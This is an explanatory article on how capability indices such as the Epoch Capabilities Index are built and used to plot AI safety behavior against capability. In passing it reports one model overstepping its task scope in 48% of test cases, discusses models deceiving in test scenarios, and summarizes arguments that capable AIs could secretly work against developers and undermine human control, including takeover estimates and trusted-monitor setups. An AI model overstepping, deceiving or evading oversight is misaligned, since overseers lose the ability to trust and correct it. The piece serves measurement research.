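# Composite capability indices as predictors of AI safety behavior

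## Plotting AI safety behavior against a capability score

Researchers often use a scatter plot to study how the safety of AI models changes as they become more capable. Each point is a model. The horizontal axis shows its general capability score, and the vertical axis shows a measure of its behavior, such as the share of test scenarios in which it deceives the person it works for. If the points rise to the right, the more capable models in the sample deceive more often, and a downward trend means the opposite. If the points show no pattern, capability and deception are largely unrelated in that sample.

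The score on the horizontal axis is usually a composite capability index, a single number that summarizes a model's results on many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred math problems scored by the percentage a model solves. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research institute Epoch AI computes it from about 40 benchmarks by statistically estimating the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together. Epoch AI likens it to an IQ test. The ECI is meant to measure a broad ability that helps with many tasks, so a model that excels in one specialty can still score low.

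An ECI value has meaning only relative to other values on the scale. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort (OpenAI, August 2025). One of Epoch's data tables lists GPT-5 at high effort as 149.6. The scale has no maximum. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top. Hong gave both models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met Epoch's standard for an employee. The public scale also leaves out some stronger models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)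 that an unreleased Anthropic model from November scores well above Fable 5.2 on the company's internal composite measure.

ECI scores also change over time. Epoch fits its statistical model to all the data at once, so new results can shift the score of an AI model whose own results have not changed. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 when Lee broke it down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 by November. Around then Epoch also changed its estimation method, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. That change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Anyone who plots ECI values should still record the date they copied them.

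### Why not use something simpler

Release dates are free and undisputed, but models released at about the same time can differ widely in capability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, and the French company Mistral released Mistral Medium 3.5 five days later. A plot against release date would put them at almost the same place on the horizontal axis, but Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 at 158.7 and Mistral Medium 3.5 at 142.5. That gap is more than a year of progress at the frontier, where the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer) appeared in September 2024. OpenAI's o1 had already reached 142.7 in December 2024.

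A single benchmark works poorly as the capability score because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, by Epoch AI's estimate. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5 at high effort solved 91% of the competition set. GSM8K can show almost none of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nearly every model from 2023 scores within a few points of zero on the competition set. A plot that includes both generations needs a score that puts results from both tests on one scale.

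Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, would be a natural axis, but developers seldom publish it. When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that compute figures are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. In December 2026 Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that people often overestimate the figure, as 机器之心 reported. This gives only an upper bound for most of that year's Claude models, and a plot needs a value for each model. Pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, is another candidate, but labs rarely share that either, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

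### Capability and propensity

Safety behavior is what a model does where harm, honesty or human oversight is at stake, and researchers express it as a rate or a score. Plotting it against a capability score makes sense only if the horizontal axis measures capability (what a model is able to do) and the vertical axis measures mostly propensity (what it tends to do). It is hard to guarantee that the vertical axis does this. For example, a model with a deception rate of zero may have no tendency to deceive, or it may be too weak to keep a false story consistent.

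A real value for the vertical axis comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model. OpenAI built an evaluation that hands a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its intended scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI tested without the safeguards it has in normal use, overstepped in 48% of cases. For GPT-6 Astra the figure was zero. Astra is the stronger model and could presumably have overstepped just as Sol did, so the change looks like one of propensity. (Unless some of the tasks that defeated Sol were simply within Astra's reach, in which case Astra had less occasion to overstep.)

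People often say that risk rises with capability, but that claim combines several others. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* separates them. One is about propensity, since a model that can do more hidden reasoning is more likely to end up working against its developers without their noticing. Another is about deployment, since people give more capable models more freedom and check their work less. The last is about capability itself, since undermining human control is difficult and a stronger model is more likely to succeed.

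Only the claim about propensity predicts a slope on the plot. Risk could climb steeply while the rate of bad behavior stayed flat, because each bad act did more damage. The essay guesses that, with no special effort against hidden misalignment, the danger from AIs that triple the pace of AI research is about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The guess is closer to 5% for a tenfold speedup and 25% for AIs just able to automate the research fully. The essay calls these numbers very uncertain. They also cover all the mechanisms at once, so they don't predict values on a vertical axis that records how often a model lies in a test. A flat line would be only weak evidence against the claim about propensity, since the worry there is about models whose misalignment the tests fail to catch.

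### What each use demands of the index

Researchers put such plots to three uses, and an index can be good enough for one of them and not for another.

The most ambitious use of these plots is projection. A laboratory that expects to have a stronger model next year fits a line through the existing points and extends it to higher capability scores. This requires the distances between scores to be meaningful. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. It adds that other quantities need not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete in tests by the evaluator METR, so a linear rise in ECI corresponded to exponential growth in task length.

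Safety rates are also hard to extrapolate because they must stay between 0 and 100%. Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162 points and GPT-6 Astra 166, and a straight line through their two results falls by 12 percentage points for each point of ECI. Five points beyond Astra, the projected rate is minus 60%. Two models are too few for a serious projection, but a straight line through twenty would also leave the possible range eventually. A researcher can choose a curve that stays within the range, but much of the forecast then depends on that choice. The index is also less certain near the top than around GPT-5, where Epoch anchored the scale. In Epoch AI's table, the 90% interval runs from 148.6 to 150.8 for GPT-5.1 and from 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5, the strongest frontier model at the time.

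Adjusting for capability is a more modest use of the index. Suppose one developer's models deceive in 10% of scenarios and another's in 20%, and the second developer's models are also stronger. Before blaming the second developer, an analyst would compare models with equal index values. The shape of the scale matters less here than whether the index measures all developers' models in the same way. However, Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, an open model and a closed one with the same ECI are not equally capable, and comparing them favors one developer.

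The subject of the safety test can matter as much. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but on software engineering benchmarks alone, Lee puts Fable 5.1 ahead by 167 to 164. An analyst who used the overall index to adjust the two models' results on a safety test made of coding tasks would therefore correct for capability in the wrong direction. A model's settings also affect its score. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 136.2 by default and 139.2 with a large allowance for reasoning, so safety testers need to use the same settings that produced the capability score.

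Sorting models into capability groups requires the least precision from a score, because only the order of models near the boundary matters. Redwood Research describes using capability tests to help decide which weaker models a developer can treat as trusted, for instance to monitor stronger ones. But many models have similar scores, so any boundary will separate some that are hard to tell apart. A line at 158 would separate GPT-5.5, at 158.7, from Claude Opus 4.8, at 157.7, although their 90% intervals mostly overlap. Epoch's newer method quantifies this uncertainty. Bogaart and colleagues give a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only 72% that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A grouping that placed Astra above Opus 5.5 would therefore have a 28% chance of ordering them wrongly.

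### Pearson and rank correlation

Studies often summarize the plot with a correlation coefficient, a number from -1 to +1. The two common coefficients can differ widely on the same data. Here are five imaginary models, with index values in the range of real ones and invented deception rates.

| Model | Index | Rank by index | Deception rate | Rank by deception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 1 | 12% | 4 |
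| B | 140 | 2 | 10% | 2 |
| C | 145 | 3 | 11% | 3 |
| D | 150 | 4 | 9% | 1 |
| E | 160 | 5 | 40% | 5 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The average index is 145 and the average rate is 16.4%. For each model, we multiply its difference from the average index by its difference from the average rate. Model A is 15 below the average index and 4.4 points below the average rate, so its product is +66. The five products add up to 415. Given the spread of the two columns, the largest possible sum is √(500 × 701.2), or about 592. Dividing 415 by 592 gives a correlation of 0.70, which many readers would call strong.

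Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the models. The two ranks differ by 3 for models A and D and are equal for the rest, so the squared differences d² add up to 18. For n models without ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 108/120, or 0.10, close to no relation.

Model E accounts for the disagreement. It contributes 354 of the 415 in the Pearson sum but is only fifth in the ranking. Without it, the sign flips, and the other four models have a Pearson correlation of -0.83 and a rank correlation of -0.80.

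Rank correlation has an advantage with capability indices because it depends only on the order of the scores, and the spacing of ECI scores depends on Epoch's statistical assumptions. However, it ignores the size of differences in behavior. A jump from 9% to 40% would matter to a safety researcher, but it gives the same rank correlation as a jump from 9% to 13% if the order of the models is the same.

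### Does the index improve a forecast?

An index can correlate strongly with safety behavior among tested models and still fail to improve forecasts for untested ones. Suppose that, of the same five models, only A to D have been tested. Their correlation is -0.83, and a line fitted to them predicts that E, with an index of 160, will deceive in about 8% of scenarios. Guessing the average of the four, without using the index, gives 10.5%. E actually deceives in 40% of scenarios, so both forecasts are far too low, and the one that used the index is worse.

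An apparent relation can also be real and still have little to do with capability. If both axes use some of the same tests, or if the safety test rewards competence, the points will line up whatever the models' tendencies are. Related models also complicate the plot. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on the same day in July 2026, and counting them as three points probably adds less independent evidence than three unrelated models would. The fall in overstepping from 48% to zero between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is similarly hard to interpret. OpenAI credits Astra to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and it wrote the evaluation with an earlier incident in mind. Because the index rose and the overstepping stopped in the same generation, those two points cannot separate the effect of greater capability from the effect of OpenAI's work on the problem.

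## How many benchmark results become one capability score

The ECI starts as a table of scores, with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. Most of the cells are empty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the index using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A full table of that size would hold 6,802 scores, but the paper had 1,324, or about 19%. The gaps are systematic, because few people run an old model on a hard new benchmark, or a new model on a benchmark where earlier models already scored near the maximum.

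Gaps like these make a plain average misleading. Here are three imaginary models and two imaginary benchmarks.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Y | no result | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Z | 0.95 | no result | 0.95 |

Model Z has the highest average, but it was not tested on the hard benchmark. Model Y has the only good score on that benchmark and is probably the strongest of the three. To check that, we need to estimate how much harder the benchmark is than the others. We can do this with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing. IRT estimates test-takers' ability and test difficulty together, which lets examiners compare students who took different exams.

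### One score per cell

Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself, with the same setup for every model. In the paper's data, these were FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), SWE-Bench Verified (bug fixes in real software) and two other math tests. The remaining results come from benchmark creators, public leaderboards and AI developers, who may publish only favorable results. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, its own runs and independent leaderboards limit that bias because they report results however they turn out. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, which rules out Elo-style ratings, a system from chess that some leaderboards apply to head-to-head votes.

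A model can have several results on one benchmark, since users can often choose how long it reasons. Ho and colleagues keep the highest. An older Epoch AI listing gave each reasoning setting its own row. In that listing, GPT-5 scored higher at high effort than at medium effort on competition math (91% to 87%) and FrontierMath (27% to 25%), but its ECI at high effort was 0.4 points lower, so the two rows' other results must explain the difference. Epoch now publishes one value per model and uses the model's best score on each benchmark, according to *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent reconstruction of the index by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab.

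A model's best scores on different benchmarks can come from different settings. In the older listing, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 82% of the competition problems at high effort, but on FrontierMath it did slightly better at medium effort, with 19% against 17%. Combining its best scores would therefore mix results from two settings. A safety test usually runs a model in one setting, and the capability index may have no score for exactly that setting.

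### From capability to expected score

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects a model to a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The right-hand side is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each AI model has one capability value, its ECI. Each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale and a slope, which sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

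Suppose the easy benchmark in the table has a difficulty of 130, the hard one has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability score of 140 is 10 points above the easy benchmark. Multiplying 10 by the slope gives 2, so the model's expected score on that benchmark is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. It is 10 points below the hard benchmark, so its expected score there is 1 / (1 + e²), or 0.12. These match model X's results, so X's capability score is 140.

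To place a model from a single result, we run the formula backwards:

capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

For model Y, whose only result is 0.73 on the hard benchmark, this gives 150 + 0.995 / 0.2, or about 155. Model Z's 0.95 on the easy benchmark gives about 145. Y therefore scores about 10 points above Z, although its average was 22 percentage points lower.

Some benchmarks have much steeper slopes than others. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. Going from an ECI of 140 to 150 should raise a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark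 separates models well only when they are close to its difficulty, because the rest all score near 0 or 100%.

### Comparing models with no benchmark in common

The example assumed that the two difficulties were known. In practice they must be estimated from the same table of scores, which is possible here because model X took both tests. If both slopes are 0.2, X's score of 0.88 puts it 10 points above the easy benchmark and its score of 0.12 puts it 10 points below the hard one, so the benchmarks are 20 points apart. Z is about 15 points above the easy benchmark and Y is about 5 points above the hard one, so Y leads Z by about 10 points, even though the two models never took the same test.

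An error in one model's score can also change the comparison between two other models. If X had been lucky and scored 0.18 on the hard benchmark, the two benchmarks would seem less than 18 points apart, and Y's lead over Z would shrink to less than 8 points, even though neither Y's nor Z's own results would have changed.

Slopes are also unknown at the start, and one shared model can't determine them. If scores had no noise, two models of different strength that took both tests would be just enough. Real scores are noisy, so the method needs many such models, preferably with scores in the middle of each curve. Epoch AI's older listing for three math benchmarks has both GSM8K and competition math results for only five models, including two versions of GPT-4. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on the competition problems. These scores provide little evidence of how far apart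 the two tests are in difficulty, so the method has to link them mostly through benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

### Fitting all the values together

Ho and colleagues start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard optimization program then adjusts all of them together to reduce the squared differences between the predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values keeps poorly measured ones from becoming extreme. The calculation takes a few seconds.

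A model's results on different benchmarks rarely correspond to the same capability. For example, a hypothetical fourth model scores 0.88 on the easy benchmark, which corresponds to a capability of 140, and 0.20 on the hard one, which corresponds to 143. If we hold the benchmarks fixed and leave out the penalty, the squared error is smallest at 142.4. This estimate is closer to 143 because the hard benchmark's curve is steeper at that point, so a change of one ECI point changes the model's predicted score more on the hard benchmark than on the easy one. Some results therefore affect the estimate more than others, even though no one assigns them weights.

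The real fit also estimates the difficulty of each benchmark. At launch, Epoch AI explained that models count as more capable if they score well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models fail them. Because each estimate depends on the other, the fit solves for both together, as with two equations in two unknowns. A poor result by a strong model slightly lowers the model's estimated capability and slightly raises the benchmark's estimated difficulty. The model's scores on other benchmarks and other models' scores on the same benchmark determine the size of each change.

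The ECI treats a whole benchmark as a single item, whereas psychologists usually fit IRT to individual questions, each answered rightly or wrongly. Epoch does this because many sources publish only the overall percentage. This lets Epoch use far more benchmarks, but it makes the result depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, its questions would count roughly twice.

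### Fixing the scale

Benchmark scores alone can't determine the numbers on the scale. If we add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, the differences between them stay the same, and so do all the predicted scores. If we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope, the predictions also stay the same. So someone has to choose a zero point and a unit, as with temperature in Celsius.

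Ho and colleagues set the scale with one benchmark, WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. They gave it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 at high effort scores 2.65. The public index sets its scale with two models instead, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI first used GPT-5 at medium effort for the upper anchor, but no longer specifies an effort level now that each model has a single entry.

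Raw capabilities convert linearly to the public scale. The original GPT-4 has a raw capability of 1.60, which is 0.21 below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are 20 points apart on the public scale and 0.84 apart in raw units, using GPT-5 at high effort in place of medium. GPT-4 should therefore be 0.21 / 0.84 × 20 = 5 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, at 125. A later table by Epoch AI gives it 126.2, and newer data and the different GPT-5 setting can easily account for the gap of about one point.

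### What the Bayesian revision changed

The original method gives one best value for each capability, with an improvised error bar. Ho and colleagues set the bar's length by moving one model's capability away from its best value until the total error of the fit rose by 5%. The bar shows how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but not how likely the true value is to lie within it. Epoch's 2026 revision keeps the formula but estimates a probability distribution for every capability, difficulty and slope.

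In a Bayesian analysis, priors describe how plausible each value is before the data are considered. Epoch AI uses flat priors for capability and difficulty, so every value from −50 to 50 on the raw scale is equally plausible. It doesn't use release dates, developers or training compute to set these priors. The priors for slopes are more informative, because slopes must be positive and the method estimates from the data how widely they usually vary. A benchmark with few results therefore gets a slope close to the typical one unless its scores are strong evidence for a different one.

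The revision also handles noise differently. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* describes a benchmark score as a measurement with an error bar on the capability scale, and notes that scores tend to vary less near the ends of the curve than in the middle. Epoch AI builds this in by setting the standard deviation of a score to

2 × noise × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

and estimating the noise level separately for each benchmark. With a noise level of 0.1, a model with an expected score of 50% typically lands within 10 percentage points of it. At an expected score of 95%, the standard deviation falls to 4.4 points. A five-point miss is therefore unremarkable in the middle of the range and more surprising near the top.

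A sampling program then produces thousands of draws, each a complete set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that is reasonably compatible with the scores. Epoch shifts and stretches every draw so that the two anchor models keep their values. A model's published ECI is its average over the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The anchors have no interval because their values are the same in every draw. Uncertainty about their capability is instead included in the intervals of all the other models, which Epoch measures relative to the anchors.

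The draws also allow direct comparisons between models. Suppose that in five draws model P gets 161, 163, 165, 167 and 169, while model Q gets 159, 162, 163, 168 and 166. Their ranges overlap almost entirely, but P is ahead in four of the five draws, which gives it an 80% chance of being the more capable model. This probability can't be calculated from the two separate intervals, because they don't show that the models' scores tend to rise and fall together. If a benchmark that both models took is harder than it seemed, both scores should be higher, and their order may not change. The 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 comes from this kind of comparison.

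Epoch has also tightened its rule for including models. The paper required results on at least four benchmarks. Epoch now requires at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, because scores near a benchmark's floor or ceiling barely narrow the estimate of a model's capability. If a model qualifies, Epoch still uses its scores outside that range.

### Weighted averages

Other composite capability indices avoid statistical estimation by using the same tests for every model. The testing company Artificial Analysis does this for its Intelligence Index, whose current version, 5.0.1, is a weighted average of nine evaluations.

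| Category (25% each) | Evaluations and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 (hard subset) 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Anyone can check the arithmetic. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. The mean of the four is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. (Rounding accounts for some of these small gaps. AA-Briefcase ratings that change after Artificial Analysis has fixed a model's total account for others.)

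Artificial Analysis chose the weights by judgment. A gain of 10 percentage points on FrontierCode adds 1.5 points to the index, while the same gain on GDP.pdf adds 0.5, regardless of which is harder to achieve. The company also had to choose how to convert results from AA-Briefcase, which produces Elo ratings, a kind of result that the ECI leaves out. It subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort, whose rating is defined as 1,000, gets 0.25. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, differences on AA-Briefcase would count twice as much.

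Some of the index's components are also closer to measures of conduct than of ability. A third of the AA-Omniscience weight rewards a low hallucination rate, and AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task in which the model breaks a guardrail. Researchers who plot honesty or rule-following against this index would therefore be measuring a little of the same behavior on both axes.

An advantage of a weighted average over the ECI is that new results for one model normally don't change the scores of the others. However, it depends on a fixed set of tests, and Artificial Analysis often changes the set. In August 2026, version 4.1.1 upgraded the models that grade the answers and updated a banking test. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores as a result, with Claude Opus 5 in first place at 63. Version 5.0.1 no longer includes the banking test. A 63 from August and a 63 from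 December are therefore based on different tests, and the index has no estimates of test difficulty that would make them comparable.

### Principal components

A third method derives its weights from the data. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, called the first component. When this component reflects general ability, a model's value on it serves as its capability score.

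If two benchmarks are each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their scores correlate at 0.8 across models, the first principal component weights them equally and accounts for (1 + 0.8) / 2, or 90%, of the total variance. The remaining 10% lies in the difference between the two scores, which is large for models that do well on one benchmark and badly on the other. With more benchmarks, those that correlate strongly with most of the others get larger weights than those that don't.

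For language models, the first component usually dominates. Ho and colleagues cite Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), who found that a few components explain much of the variation in benchmark scores. They also cite an analysis by Burnham (2025) of nearly the same data as theirs, in which the first component roughly matches their capability estimate. The agreement between such different calculations is reassuring, although they share the benchmarks and any bias in them.

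Basic principal component analysis needs a complete table, so a researcher has to drop models and benchmarks or estimate the missing scores. Like a weighted average, it also gives equal weight to equal percentage-point gains on a benchmark. Under the ECI formula with a slope of 0.2, however, going from 45% to 55% takes 2 points of capability, while going from 88% to 98% takes 9.5. Models near the top of a benchmark can therefore look more alike under a principal component or an average than under the ECI.

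### What a single score assumes

All three constructions assume that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues state that this assumption is false, but they adopt it for simplicity, to see whether the results would still be informative, and they largely were. Their formula, which uses only a model's capability and two parameters for each benchmark, explained on average 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. They calculated these figures on the same scores they used to fit the formula, so the figures don't show how well it predicts new results.

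A single score can still be far off for individual models. In Epoch AI's older listing, Falcon-40B has an ECI of 104.4 and solved 25% of GSM8K, while Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B has an ECI of 104.2 and solved 66%. The index predicts nearly the same GSM8K result for both, so it must be far off for at least one. A single score fits humans even worse. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people do almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. One scale can't rank the difficulty of the two benchmarks both ways. The same project shows why Epoch might stay with one number. Its table of results was only 6% full, and a version with four separate skills did not give a single answer until the researchers added assumptions about which test-takers should outperform which.

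The ECI formula also assumes that expected scores never fall as capability rises. The revised version allows only positive slopes, so if stronger models systematically did worse on a benchmark, it would have to treat the decline as noise around a nearly flat curve. This matters little for math problems but would be a problem if someone wanted to add a safety test to the table.

Finally, the formula assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape once we shift and stretch it. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns about 25%, so a curve that starts at 0 is the wrong shape for the raw percentages. The four-axis project therefore starts each benchmark's curve at its guessing rate. At the top of the curve, errors in a benchmark's answer key can make a perfect score unattainable.

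### Are the intervals really equal?

Epoch claims that the scale is linear, so that a 10-point gain means the same at 100 as at 140. The claim depends on this assumption of a common shape. The formula makes the intervals equal in the sense that a 10-point gain always multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark (the share of successes divided by the share of failures) by the same factor. With a slope of 0.2, that factor is e², or about 7.4.

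Critics object that the equality comes from the formula and that the benchmark results did not establish it. A change of scale makes the objection concrete. Define a new score that is 1 for a model at an ECI of 130 and doubles with every 5 ECI points. A model at 140 gets 4 and a model at 150 gets 16. Convert the benchmark difficulties in the same way. For a slope of 0.2, the formula then becomes

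expected score = 1 / (1 + (difficulty / capability)^1.44)

Model X, with a new capability of 4, still has an expected score of 0.88 on the easy benchmark, whose new difficulty is 1. All other predictions and the order of the models also stay the same. But the steps from 130 to 140 and from 140 to 150, which were equal on the ECI scale, are now 3 and 12 units. Both scales predict identical scores, so no benchmark result could favor one over the other. The ECI scale measures capability by differences and the new one by ratios, and the choice between them is a matter of convention.

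The alternative scale is plausible. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their capability estimates and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The line explained 85% of the variance, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data for the same fit. By their equation, the gap of 0.84 raw units between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 corresponds to tasks about 22 times as long. Hours and ECI points therefore put the models in much the same order but differ greatly in how much improvement they show.

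Epoch has some evidence that its scale has equal intervals. The best capability scores rise in a fairly straight line over time, even though the fit uses no dates. This regularity is convenient for forecasting, but it doesn't prove that the intervals are equal, because capability itself might have grown unevenly. Benchmark developers also aim their tests at the models of the day, so the tests change along with the models.

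The dispute matters when someone interprets a change in the trend. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of frontier progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 raw units a year. When they ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so the method alone gives only modest support for a real change. Critics say the change could instead come from the many new tests of math, coding and multi-step reasoning that appeared at about the same time. Each benchmark's estimated slope should correct for tests that separate models more sharply, but the correction is complete only if the old and new benchmarks share the same shape of curve.

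The choice of scale can change the shape of a trend in safety behavior without changing its direction. Suppose a deception rate is 10% at an ECI of 130, 20% at 140 and 30% at 150. Plotted against the ECI, the points form a straight line, and a researcher might project 40% at 160. On the doubling scale, the same models score 1, 4 and 16, and the rate appears to level off. A straight line through the last two points would reach 70% at 64 units, which corresponds to an ECI of 160.

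## What happens to the score when benchmarks saturate

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can outlast any benchmark in it because Epoch AI adds harder benchmarks and keeps the old ones. At launch, the index still included GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU and WinoGrande. These tests barely distinguish new models from each other, but they still help place older ones, because an older model's score in the middle of a test's range is as informative now as it was then. Epoch can put GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale because intermediate models were evaluated on both old and new tests.

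Epoch therefore called the index "saturation-proof". That description suits older models better than new ones. If a model answered every question on every benchmark correctly, the data would set no upper limit on its capability, because a higher value would always fit slightly better. Epoch's current rule, which requires four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, would leave this model out of the index. For its math and coding indices, Epoch similarly requires at least two scores between 5% and 95% in the subject. The strongest model, which safety researchers most want to plot, could therefore have no score.

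The index needs a steady supply of harder tests. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a model must gain about 22 index points to go from 10% to 90%. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, frontier models would do that in about 19 months. ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, would last about 18 months, and WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, almost four years. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* expects new benchmarks to become increasingly expensive as AI takes on more impressive tasks. He suspects that people will keep paying for them because knowing what AI can do will also become more important.

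When a very hard benchmark is new, most models score near zero on it, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. The first model to do well on one may then receive too high a capability score, until results from other models lower the difficulty estimate.

### How small errors grow near the ceiling

Under the ECI formula, a model's expected score p rises with capability at a rate of

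slope × p × (1 − p)

per index point. Dividing an error in the score by this rate gives the approximate error in the capability estimate. Here are the results for a single benchmark with a slope of 0.2.

| Expected score | Gain in score per index point | Index shift from a one-point scoring error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 percentage points | 0.2 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 1.1 |
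| 98% | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 5.1 |

An error of one percentage point in a benchmark score changes the capability estimate about 13 times as much at 98% as at 50%. Because the curve flattens as it approaches 100%, an upward error also changes the estimate more than a downward one. Moving from 98% to 99% takes 3.5 index points, while moving from 98% to 97% takes 2.1. At 100%, the formula gives no finite capability.

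Random noise matters less than you would expect from the table, because scores vary less near the ceiling. With a noise level of 0.1 in Epoch's Bayesian method, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% and 2.8 at 98%. These equal 2.0 and 7.1 index points, so a score near the ceiling is about three and a half times as imprecise as one in the middle, and the fit gives it correspondingly little weight. A mistake in the answer key, however, lowers strong models' scores by the same number of points no matter how steady their performance is.

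The table also depends on the S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%. In cross-validation (predicting scores held back from the fit), the straight line explained 86.8% of the variance and the S-curve explained 86.4%. But the two differ near the top of the range. If both rise by 5 percentage points per index point in the middle, going from 88% to 98% takes 2 index points on the straight line and 9.5 on the S-curve. Both fit the benchmark data about equally well, so the distance between two models with nearly perfect scores depends largely on which curve is assumed.

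### Wrong answer keys

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, so that even a perfect model scores 95%. With a correct key, one model would score 98% and a stronger one 99.5%, which puts them 7 index points apart at a slope of 0.2. With the faulty key they score 93.1% and 94.5%, and the formula puts them only 1.2 points apart. (The real fit could absorb some of this by changing the benchmark's slope or difficulty.)

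If the ceiling is known, the correction is simple:

corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum score − guessing rate)

Dividing the first model's score of 93.1% by the maximum score of 95% recovers 98%. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this correction to WeirdML, whose creator supplies guessing rates and maximum scores. Most benchmarks lack these figures, and their maximum scores can be lower than expected.

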